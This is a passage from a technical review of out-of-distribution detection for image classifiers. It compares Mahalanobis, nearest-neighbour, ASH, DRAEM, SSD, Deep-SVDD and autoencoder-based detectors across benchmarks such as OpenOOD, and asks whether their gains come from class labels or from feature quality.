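Lee and colleagues had reported AUROCs of up to 99% for the Mahalanobis detector with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. In OpenOOD, its AUROC was 88.8% on far-OOD images and 66.5% on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its near-OOD AUROC was 51.4%, slightly worse than Deep-SVDD's.

Some of this drop was predictable, because Lee and colleagues tuned on outliers from each test set and did not test on pairs as close as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues tried only the five most common values of each setting and chose among them using a separate validation set. They do not say which layers their Mahalanobis detector used.

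In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested the single-layer and multi-layer versions separately. The table gives AUROCs on near-OOD data, then far-OOD data. The CIFAR results are for a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
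| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% / 73.9% | 46.3% / 66.0% | 49.7% / 67.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

The version with several layers is weaker in every column, although it was stronger in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Tuning is probably only part of the reason. Two of the three OOD sets on which Lee and colleagues tested their CIFAR classifiers consisted of shrunken photographs. Zhang and colleagues excluded such images because resizing leaves traces, and the early layers may have been detecting those traces in Lee and colleagues' tests.

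The single-layer detector's near-OOD figure for CIFAR-10 also rose from 66.5% to 84.2% between the two versions of OpenOOD, although the near-OOD sets are almost the same. Retraining alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the standard deviation over Zhang and colleagues' three training runs was 2.4 points. The first version may have used other layers or settings, or contained an error. Zhang and colleagues mention fixing implementation bugs but don't say whether this was one of them. The later figure is the better one to use for a single-layer Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10.

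The Mahalanobis detector is weak on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, either in both versions of OpenOOD or in the later one, and here the distance itself seems to be at fault. The plain Mahalanobis distance, the relative distance and the nearest-neighbour distance all use the same layer of the same CIFAR-100 classifiers. The plain distance has a near-OOD AUROC of 58.7%, while the other two both reach 80.2%, so the features contain usable information about unknown classes that the plain distance fails to extract.

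ODIN's results are another reason to judge a classifier separately from any one detector built on it. ODIN led OD-test, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the untuned top probability in both versions of OpenOOD. On ImageNet, it was slightly worse than the top probability on near-OOD data and about four points better on far-OOD data.

### Detectors trained on artificial defects

CutPaste and DRAEM come from industrial inspection, where the task is to find scratches and other small flaws. Neither uses the protected classifier or class labels. CutPaste cuts a patch out of a normal image, pastes it back in altered form, and trains a network to tell the result from untouched images. DRAEM trains one network to rebuild images and a second to compare each image with its rebuilt version and find artificial defects.

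Both methods therefore train on artificial examples of abnormal images, unlike a plain autoencoder or Deep-SVDD. This difference may explain why CutPaste and DRAEM scored more than 20 points higher than Deep-SVDD on CIFAR-10, although doubts about the Deep-SVDD implementation apply here too.

On CIFAR-10, DRAEM and CutPaste still scored about 6 to 10 points below the detector that uses the classifier's top probability. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, however, DRAEM (85.4%) and CutPaste (83.3%) beat ViM (82.4%), the best detector on an ordinarily trained classifier. Generalized ODIN (86.0%) and PixMix (85.5%), which change how the classifier is trained, did slightly better than DRAEM. PixMix blends training images with other pictures.

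The far-OOD images are the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the reversal came mostly from the classifier-based detectors getting worse. When the normal data changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the top probability lost 12 points and the nearest-neighbour detector lost more than 10, while DRAEM gained only two and CutPaste stayed level. The classifier may have become less useful for detection because sorting images into a hundred classes is harder. It got only 77% of the CIFAR-100 test images right, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10 in the later version of the benchmark. CutPaste and DRAEM don't use labels, so adding classes doesn't make their training harder in this way.

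DRAEM's result may also be inflated by overlap between its training and test images. Its inventors made their artificial defects from the Describable Textures Dataset, which contains 5,640 photographs. OpenOOD's far-OOD group includes 5,640 texture photographs, apparently the same ones. Yang and colleagues do not say which textures they used to train DRAEM, so the overlap is likely but unconfirmed.

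By a rough calculation, the overlap could at worst account for DRAEM's whole lead over ViM, leaving the two about level. If the overlap gave DRAEM a perfect 100% on textures, and the average weights all four far-OOD sets equally, DRAEM averaged 80.5% on the other three. ViM scored 86.3% on textures with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 in Yang, Kim and Bahk's *CORE* (2026), a recent comparison of detectors. If ViM did equally well on textures in OpenOOD, it averaged about 81.1% on the other three sets.

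CutPaste doesn't have this problem, because it takes its patches from the normal images. But its lead over ViM is less than one point, and Yang and colleagues ran every method only once. In the later version, ViM's far-OOD result on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs. The safest conclusion is that CutPaste and DRAEM matched the best detectors on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, far above Deep-SVDD's 49.1%.

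DRAEM and CutPaste had no such advantage on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, both scored 7 to 8 points below the top probability. Yang and colleagues also split single datasets by class, training on some classes and using the rest as outliers, so that both groups had the same style. With six MNIST digits as normal and four as outliers, the top probability reached 96.2%, DRAEM 57.7% and CutPaste 46.5%. An unfamiliar digit contains no pasted patch or foreign texture, so a network trained to detect those is unlikely to reject it.

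Results on photographs were more mixed, and they show that a classifier does not guarantee an advantage even when the outliers are unknown classes in the same style. With six CIFAR-10 classes as normal and four as outliers, CutPaste scored 84.0%, close to the 85.3% from the classifier's top probability, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 42.9%. With 20 TinyImageNet classes as normal and 180 as outliers, DRAEM scored 75.1%, slightly above the top probability's 73.0%.

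### The same detector on another network

The OpenOOD v1.5 results also show that no classifier-based detector is best on every dataset. ASH, which sets many of the activations in a late layer to zero and simplifies the rest before the network finishes its computation, is among the worst detectors on CIFAR-10 and among the best on ImageNet. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked more than 20 detectors by their average AUROC on these tests in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ASH came seventeenth on CIFAR-10 and second on ImageNet, while the nearest-neighbour detector came first on CIFAR-10 and sixteenth on ImageNet.

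Changing the network can have an even larger effect than changing the data. In another of Mondal and colleagues' comparisons, a variant of ASH averaged 90.3% on eight OOD sets with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. With a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the same variant averaged 18.5%, usually scoring OOD images as more normal than ImageNet images. The average for the top probability barely changed, from 76.3% with the ResNet-50 to 77.4% with the ViT.

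Yang, Kim and Bahk found similar collapses when they tested 16 existing detectors and one of their own on five networks. The table gives average AUROCs over eight OOD sets for each network. Swin is another transformer.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
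| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 81.5% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| ASH | 80.8% | 77.4% | 83.7% | 36.8% | 53.4% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

The plain Mahalanobis detector beats the top probability on two of the five networks and loses on three, by as much as 15 points. A benchmark with only one network could therefore favor either deep features or outputs, depending on the network. When every feature vector is scaled to length 1, as Müller and Hein proposed, the Mahalanobis detector beats the top probability on all five.

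ASH and the nearest-neighbour detector failed on the ViT for different reasons. ASH relies on most activations being small or zero, as they are in networks with ReLU units, but a transformer spreads its activations more evenly. The nearest-neighbour detector failed mainly because it had too few reference images. For ImageNet, Yang, Kim and Bahk gave each detector about 1% of the training images, or roughly 13 per class. With that sample, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC on the ViT was 44.8%. It fell to 37.0% with 10% of the images, then rose to 77.8% with all of them.

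CORE, the paper's own detector, splits an input's feature vector into two parts. One part lies along the predicted class's weights and determines that class's logit, and the other is the remainder. For normal images of one class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction. CORE checks whether a new input's remainder points that way and adds the result to a score computed from the logits. Over the five networks, the logit score alone averaged 80.6%, the direction score alone 81.3%, and the two together 84.9%. The features evidently contain information about OOD inputs that the logits lack, but the logits are still worth using.

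*CORE* and Mondal and colleagues' paper each introduce a new detector that does very well in their own comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the exact ranking of the best detectors. The collapses are more trustworthy because they affect other researchers' methods in similar ways in both papers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared existing detectors on a VGG-13 network trained from scratch and on a ViT pretrained on a large outside dataset. They used statistical tests on the rankings to find groups of leading detectors that were too close to separate.

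On the VGG-13, detectors based on the size of the logits did well on near-OOD data. On more distant data, the leading detectors measured distances to training images, typical class features or the boundaries between classes. On the ViT, two other methods were consistently among the leaders. One uses the gradients of the classifier's output. The other compresses and rebuilds the classifier's features and measures the error, so an autoencoder's approach can work well on features instead of pixels.

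Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to how tightly the networks group their features. In the VGG-13, the features of each class gathered closely around the class mean, especially with TinyImageNet's 200 classes, so distance from a class mean was informative. The ViT's classes were more loosely grouped, and their means matched the classifier's weights less well. They conclude that the learned features matter more than how sophisticated the scoring rule is. However, their two networks differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't show which is responsible. They also did not fully check whether the ViT's earlier training had included some of the OOD classes.

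Training can affect OOD detection even when the architecture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends each training photograph with altered copies of itself and was not designed for OOD detection. On near-OOD data for ImageNet, AugMix raised the AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH and from 76.0% to 77.5% for the top probability.

### Classifier-independent detectors disappear

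OpenOOD v1.5 omits Deep-SVDD, CutPaste and DRAEM. It also omits PatchCore, another inspection method, which exceeded the 48-hour time limit on the OOD tests in the first version of OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues' formal description of the task largely excludes such methods, because it defines the detector as G(x; f), a function of the input x and the classifier f. The three comparisons from 2026 also omit autoencoders and Deep-SVDD, and focus on ways of scoring a trained classifier's outputs and features.

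For natural photographs, the evidence against classifier-independent detectors therefore comes largely from tests from 2018 to 2022, while classifier-based detectors have continued to improve on shared benchmarks. Newer independent detectors might do better. DUO, the diffusion detector from Javid and colleagues, scores 87.6% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. This is about the same as the top probability's near-OOD average of 88.0% in OpenOOD v1.5, although that average also includes TinyImageNet. DUO is still far behind when the two CIFAR sets are swapped.

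DRAEM's result on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100 has not been properly retested either. DRAEM scored 85.4%, while relative Mahalanobis distance, the best detector on an ordinarily trained classifier in OpenOOD v1.5, scored 82.9%. But OpenOOD v1.5 replaced FashionMNIST with images of house numbers, and DRAEM's score comes from a single run. Running DRAEM several times on the newer test sets, with defects made from other textures, would show whether the lead is real.

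## Does the gain come from the classifier, its labels or the quality of the features?

On ordinary photographs, detectors that use a trained classifier's features usually beat autoencoders and Deep-SVDD. This may be because the detector uses the same features as the classifier it protects, or because training on class labels made those features reflect the differences between images that matter. The features could also just represent the content of images well, in which case any other network that does so would work as well.

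If it matters that the detector and the classifier share features, features from another, equally good network should work less well. If labels matter, features learned without them should work less well. If only feature quality matters, neither change should do much harm. Song and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations because it changed all three factors at once.

### Features learned without labels

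Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, kept the Mahalanobis distance but trained the network on unlabelled images. Their detector, also called SSD, uses contrastive learning. It makes two altered copies of each training image, for example by changing the geometry or colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs and different images different outputs. For copy i with partner j, the loss is

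−log [exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / (sum over all other copies k of exp(u_i · u_k / τ))]

Each u is the network's output for one copy, scaled to length 1, and τ is a constant. Suppose a batch contains two images and therefore four copies. If a copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0 to both copies of the other image, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1 + 1), or 71%. Training pushes the fraction towards 100%.

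After training, SSD computes a single mean and covariance matrix for all the training features and measures a new input's Mahalanobis distance to that mean. Like an autoencoder, it does not use the classifier it protects. The table gives AUROCs from Sehwag and colleagues' paper, with the training data named first in each column.

| Detector | Class labels? | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
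|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | No | 2.5% | 51.3% | 3.0% | 51.4% |
| Deep-SVDD | No | 14.5% | 52.1% | 16.3% | 51.4% |
| SSD | No | 99.6% | 90.6% | 94.9% | 69.6% |
| Classifier features, Mahalanobis | Yes | 99.6% | 90.6% | 94.5% | 55.3% |
| Classifier's top probability | Yes | 95.9% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| SSD+ | Yes | 99.9% | 93.4% | 98.2% | 78.3% |

SSD beats the autoencoder and Deep-SVDD by 18 to 97 points without using labels or the protected classifier. A large gain over those two methods therefore requires neither, which favours feature quality as the explanation.

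The comparison with classifier features is better controlled, because both networks had the same architecture and training budget, and both detectors used the same kind of distance. Sehwag and colleagues ran this comparison on 18 dataset pairs with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10 as normal data. SSD had the higher AUROC on 13 pairs, tied on two and had the lower AUROC on three. It was ahead on all six pairs with STL-10 as normal data, by 3 to 23 points, perhaps because 5,000 labelled training images were too few to train a good classifier. They also tested ImageNet, but the two networks' results are swapped between two tables in their paper, so it is unclear which network did better.

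Labels can still help. The Mahalanobis distance is a poor way to use a CIFAR-100 classifier, as OpenOOD v1.5 also found. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, using the classifier's highest class probability as the score reached 78.0%, more than eight points above SSD. A fair test of what labels contribute has to score the network trained with labels by a method that suits it.

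SSD+ adds labels to the contrastive training by treating any two images of the same class as a matching pair. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, this raised the AUROC from 90.6% to 93.4%. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 69.6% to 72.1% using the Mahalanobis distance. The 78.3% in the table comes from a small classifier trained on the SSD+ features, with its highest class probability as the score. Labels therefore improve features that are already good, and some of the benefit appears only when the detector also uses class probabilities.

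Labels can also be too coarse to help. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five or two groups, existing detectors based on labelled training became much worse at rejecting CIFAR-100 images. A network that only has to separate two groups can ignore many differences within each group, and some of those differences may reveal an outlier.

They also trained SSD's network on CIFAR-10 with four values of τ. As τ rose from 0.001 to 0.5, classification accuracy rose from 70.8% to 90.5%, and the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 66.7% to 89.5%. Features that were better for classification were also better for detection, although τ could have affected the two separately.

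Learning without labels does not guarantee good features. Sehwag and colleagues also trained a network to predict how far an image had been rotated. It nearly matched SSD on house numbers but reached only 81.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 50.1% with the two swapped.

### Does the score need the classes?

Sehwag and colleagues also measured how well each direction in SSD's feature space separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Separation was weakest along the directions in which the training features varied most. Euclidean distance depends mainly on those directions, while the Mahalanobis distance gives all directions equal weight.

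Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar pattern in an ordinary classifier, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ignored the class means and measured each input's Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all training features. This detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 93.92%, the same as with class means. Euclidean distance to the overall mean gave 89.33%.

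This is less surprising given that ten class means differ from their overall mean in at most nine independent directions. With 512 features, we can choose axes so that the other 503 add the same amount to both distances. Class means can therefore change the ranking only through the remaining nine.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then split the feature space into the nine directions of greatest variance and the remaining 503. The table shows how well each part worked for classifying CIFAR-10 and for detecting house numbers by their distances to class means.

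| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.05% |

The 503 directions are sufficient for detection even though they are almost useless for classification. This weakens Lee and colleagues' justification of their method, since they derived the distance from how a softmax classifier separates classes. It also explains why ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector can complement each other. On TinyImageNet images, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and settings tuned on house numbers, the class-free distance reached 74.1% alone and 86.3% combined with ODIN.

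The pattern depends on the data, however. Ren and colleagues found the reverse for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the 120 directions of greatest variance were the useful ones. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the same class-free distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi used as a detector. This improved detection on all three datasets in OpenOOD v1.5. The class means therefore add something, since otherwise the subtraction would leave nothing useful.

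Kamoi and Kobayashi's wider tests, which used the full detector with several layers and the change to the input, also gave mixed results. When they tuned and tested on the same outlier dataset, the versions with and without class means were within a point of each other. When they tuned on house numbers and tested on LSUN scenes, using class means raised the AUROC from 93.0% to 98.4% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 76.7% to 43.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

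These experiments remove the labels only from the score. The features still come from a classifier trained with labels, so the experiments can't separate the effect of labels on the features from the benefit of the detector using the same features as the classifier.

### Features from another network

In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) used a network already trained to classify ImageNet, without further training. Their nearest-neighbour detector usually worked best with two neighbours. They tested it on the one-class CIFAR-10 task from the Deep-SVDD paper.

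The average AUROC was 92.5%, against 64.8% for Deep-SVDD. The lowest score for a single class, 85.5% for both birds and cats, was well above Deep-SVDD's highest, 75.9% for ships. This task has no protected classifier, so a shared view can't explain the difference.

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested in *PANDA* how much of Deep-SVDD's weakness comes from its features. They kept the autoencoder features that Deep-SVDD starts from and replaced the rest of its training with whitening, a fixed rescaling that gives every direction the same variance. The AUROC was 64.6%, nearly the same as with the full training, so pulling normal images towards a centre had added almost nothing.

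They then applied the same training objective to a network pretrained on ImageNet. To prevent collapse, they stopped training early or penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task. The table compares their one-class CIFAR-10 results with two from Sehwag and colleagues.

| Source of the features | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | – | 57.5% |
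| Autoencoder, whitened | Distance to centre | 64.6% |
| Autoencoder, then pulled towards a centre (Deep-SVDD) | Distance to centre | 64.8% |
| Contrastive learning (SSD) | Mahalanobis distance | 90.0% |
| ImageNet classifier | Nearest neighbours | 92.5% |
| ImageNet classifier, then pulled towards a centre | Distance to centre | 94.2% |
| ImageNet classifier, then pulled towards a centre | Nearest neighbours | 96.2% |

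Deep-SVDD uses the same objective and anomaly score as the detector that reached 94.2%, but it starts from different features and scores 29 points lower. The networks also differ in size, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it is still strong evidence that Deep-SVDD's main problem on photographs is its features. The poor results of autoencoder codes in OD-test also suggest that the quality of the features matters.

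The experiment still depended on labels after the classifier was replaced, because the network had learned from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs. These included some of the supposedly unknown classes, as in Fort and colleagues' tests. Reiss and colleagues reply that the same features also work on images unlike ImageNet's. On aerial photographs, the unadapted features scored 93.0% and Deep-SVDD 70.0%. On FashionMNIST's grey pictures of clothing, the scores were 94.5% and 84.8%. Overlapping classes are less likely to explain these results, but labels still contributed to the quality of the features.

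One-class results are also weak evidence of how well a detector would protect a classifier with many classes. Bergman and colleagues' detector fell from 92.5% to 71.7% when the normal CIFAR-10 images came from more than one class. In OpenOOD, the top probability of a classifier trained on six CIFAR-10 classes scored 85.3% at detecting the other four. The comparison is rough because the splits and networks differ, but the drop suggests that general-purpose features may not replace features trained to separate the normal classes.

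Better features can make detection worse if the score doesn't suit them. Reiss and colleagues tested a detector that rotates an image and checks whether a network can identify the rotation. This works if the network succeeds on normal images and fails on outliers. Starting from ImageNet features lowered the detector's AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 86.6%. The network's accuracy in predicting rotations hardly changed on normal images but rose from 51.6% to 61.3% on outliers, which made the two harder to distinguish.

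### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

An autoencoder can also work on a classifier's features. In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) began with an autoencoder for CIFAR-100 images and changed one component at a time. The features came from a Wide ResNet classifier. The table averages the results over five OOD sets, made from TinyImageNet, LSUN and another collection of scenes.

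| Version | FPR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the image | 45.9% | 86.3% |
| Rebuilds the classifier's features, plain error | 82.1% | 57.4% |
| Rebuilds the features, relative error | 15.4% | 96.5% |
| Also uses class labels to shape the code | 13.0% | 97.2% |
| Also rebuilds the features in two stages | 5.3% | 98.6% |

Switching the autoencoder's input from pixels to the classifier's features made it a much worse detector at first. The classifier tends to produce shorter feature vectors for OOD images, and short vectors tend to have small reconstruction errors. For example, if the autoencoder reconstructs an in-distribution vector (3,4) as (3,3), the error is 1. If it reconstructs an OOD vector (0.3,0.4) as (0,0), the error is only 0.5, even though the output retains nothing of the original vector.

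Zhou's relative error divides by the length of the original vector:

relative error = ‖f − f̃‖ / ‖f‖

Here f is the feature vector and f̃ is its copy. The normal vector now has an error of 1/5 = 0.2 and the foreign one has an error of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the ranking is correct. Müller and Hein later corrected the Mahalanobis distance for feature length in a similar way.

Traces of resizing can't explain all of the improvement. On cropped TinyImageNet pictures, which were not shrunk, the FPR fell from 42.0% with the image autoencoder to 5.9% with features and relative error. But the results depend on the classifier. The method works best when the classifier is very confident on normal images, so Zhou trained it without the usual penalty on large weights. This lowered a DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about five points. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the final version accepted 14.6% of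 shrunken LSUN scenes as normal, compared with 2.4% for Generalized ODIN.

The experiment shows that reconstruction error can be a good score if the autoencoder reconstructs suitable features. It doesn't show why those features are suitable, because they come from the protected classifier and were shaped by its labels. The same limit applies to the diffusion method in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* when it reconstructs a classifier's features.

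*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) applies autoencoders to features but does not use the reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder describes each feature vector with a long code in which most entries are zero. For a vision transformer, the code had 2,048 entries, of which the autoencoder kept the largest 128 or 384, depending on the layer. The detector measures the cosine similarity between an input's code and the average code of the class the classifier predicts, and averages it over four layers.

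With ImageNet as the normal data, the sparse codes averaged 92.4% AUROC over eight OOD sets on the transformer, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis detector and 87.4% for nearest neighbours. On a ResNet-50, they averaged 89.6%, only slightly above ViM's 89.3%. On SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set, they scored 64.3% with the ResNet-50, while using the largest logit scored 72.5%.

Part of the gain comes from using several layers, since earlier layers also improved the nearest-neighbour detector. The method takes its features and the predicted class from the classifier, and uses labels to compute the average codes. The results therefore support using autoencoders inside a classifier, but can't show which of the classifier's advantages matters.

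### Filling in masked patches

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, argued that classification teaches a network shortcuts for telling classes apart, while reconstruction teaches it what normal images are like. They hid patches of ImageNet-21k photographs and trained a vision transformer to predict what was missing. They then trained it to classify ImageNet-21k, and after that the normal data, and used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect out-of-distribution images.

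The finished detector reached 98.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 without any OOD examples for calibration. Li and colleagues also tested it without one or both rounds of labelled training. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Labelled training after the masked-patch task | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet-21k | 90.0% | 62.0% |
| Normal data | 94.6% | 83.7% |
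| ImageNet-21k, then normal data | 99.4% | 98.3% |

Without labels, the detector did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The two rounds of labelled training together added 56 points. A transformer that Li and colleagues pretrained by classification instead scored 93.5% on this pair, so the masked-patch task added about five points on top of labelled training. The masked-patch task improved the features, but the results don't support the claim that reconstruction can replace classification.

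These results don't show that labels are necessary either. SSD had already reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 without them. But SSD trained on CIFAR-10, whereas the masked-patch network had seen only ImageNet-21k photographs before its labelled training. Some of the improvement in the third row of the table may therefore come from seeing the normal images rather than from their labels. Training the masked-patch network further on unlabelled CIFAR images would separate the two effects.

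### A few examples of what is not normal

Song and colleagues gave OOD examples only to the classifier-based detectors. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested what happens when a method like Deep-SVDD receives some too. Their hypersphere classifier still pulls normal images towards a centre, placed at zero, but also pushes known outliers away from it. In its basic form, the loss for each image x is

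- ‖φ(x)‖² if x is normal
- −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) if x is an outlier

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre has a loss of 2.35, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of 0.05. Without outliers, only the term for normal images remains, which is the Deep-SVDD objective.

On one-class CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier reached 95.9%, compared with 64.8% for Deep-SVDD. An ordinary two-class classifier trained to separate normal images from outliers reached 96.1%. The outliers were random internet photographs, from which Ruff and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images. The Deep-SVDD figure comes from the earlier paper, so differences in the network may explain part of the gap.

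The two-class classifier needed very few outliers. On CIFAR-10, 128 were enough to make it competitive with the best methods that used none. In a similar test with 30 ImageNet classes, 64 were enough to beat earlier methods, including one that had used thousands. Even outliers from a single class worked surprisingly well, though they were different from the outliers in the test.

Several of the successful methods train a network to tell images apart, using class labels, the other images in a contrastive batch or outlier examples. Plain autoencoders and Deep-SVDD are not trained to do this, which may be why their features are so weak on photographs, although none of these experiments tests this directly.

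Ruff and colleagues looked for the reason in the images. A photograph contains information at many scales, from overall shape to fine texture, so a network may learn many ways of being abnormal from a single outlier. To test this, they blurred the 64 ImageNet outliers, which removes fine detail first. Detection quickly got worse, even with slight blurring. But blurring also makes the training outliers look less like the sharp outliers in the test, and that alone could have lowered the scores.

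Sehwag and colleagues gave SSD five images from each class of the OOD dataset used in the test, which help a detector more than random photographs do. They scored each input by its distance to the normal data minus its distance to these outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, about 50 outliers raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%. SSD+ reached the same AUROC using class labels for all 50,000 training images.

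## When do a classifier's features fail to reveal a new input?

Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart. If a new kind of object differs from the training images only in ways that don't help with that task, the classifier's features may not record the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on ID data is therefore the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. A detector built on such a classifier measures whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, but an OOD input may produce neither.

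### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it photographs of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Suppose the network has learned only two features, one for fur and one for wings. A cat is (1,0), a truck (0,0) and an airplane (0,1). A dog is also (1,0), so it lies on the cat mean, and any score computed from these two numbers is the same for both animals. A third feature for muzzle shape would distinguish the dog from a cat, but it would not help the network sort cats from vehicles.

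This is a hard case because dogs look a lot like cats and a network with three classes needs few features. Training the network to recognise foxes as well could lead it to learn features of muzzles. Similarly, Sehwag and colleagues found that detection got worse when they merged the CIFAR-10 classes into a few broad groups. But adding classes does not remove the problem, since Li and colleagues also found OOD classes that overlapped with familiar ones in a ResNet-50 trained on all thousand ImageNet classes.

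Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, show that the loss can affect even far-OOD images. They studied eight datasets whose images all share one setting, such as satellite photographs or pictures of food. The setting is the same for every class, so training gives the network no reason to represent it. They measured how many directions the features really use by the effective rank:

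effective rank = exp(−[p_1 log p_1 + … + p_d log p_d])

Here p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i. If four directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The ResNet-50 had 2,048 features, but on six of the eight datasets their effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. The class means alone can take up about that many directions, so the features held little information besides class. For photographs of rocks, which vary greatly within each class, the effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes. On these eight datasets, standard detectors sometimes accepted more than half of the images from a completely different setting.

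The features still held some information for telling OOD images from ID images. In 38 of 40 trials with ordinary training, the OOD images had larger components outside the main class directions. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual distances and output scores make poor use of this difference, which leaves open whether another score could recover it.

Their remedy uses DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images of many kinds. A detector using DINOv2's own features accepted only 1.1% of images from other settings, but 81.2% of images from new classes in the same setting. During training, the classifier also learns to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the known classes. This lowered the FPR on images from other settings by an average of 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis detector and 12.9 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

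*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a related weakness. A detector that looks only for familiar features will miss an anomaly if the network doesn't encode what makes it new. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest that some useful information reaches the last layer and is lost there. The classifier gives small weights to features that don't help separate its classes, though these features may separate known classes from unknown ones. Their detector worked best when it used the features from both before and after this weighting. It could not recover a feature that the network never learned, such as a muzzle.

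A classifier's features reveal a new input less reliably the closer it is to the training classes. Long, Zhang and colleagues sorted images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), based on how far their content was from the ordinary ImageNet classes as measured by CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text. For most detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the closest level to the furthest. The nearest-neighbour detector gained about 6.6 points per level, the top probability 5.6 and the Mahalanobis detector 3.5.

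Some of the closest images had new labels but familiar content, so a detector that accepts them makes only a minor error. For example, the OOD label "African bush elephant" is hardly different from the ImageNet class "African elephant", and an image labeled "athlete" may show someone wearing a T-shirt, which is also an ImageNet class.

### A ceiling for any score

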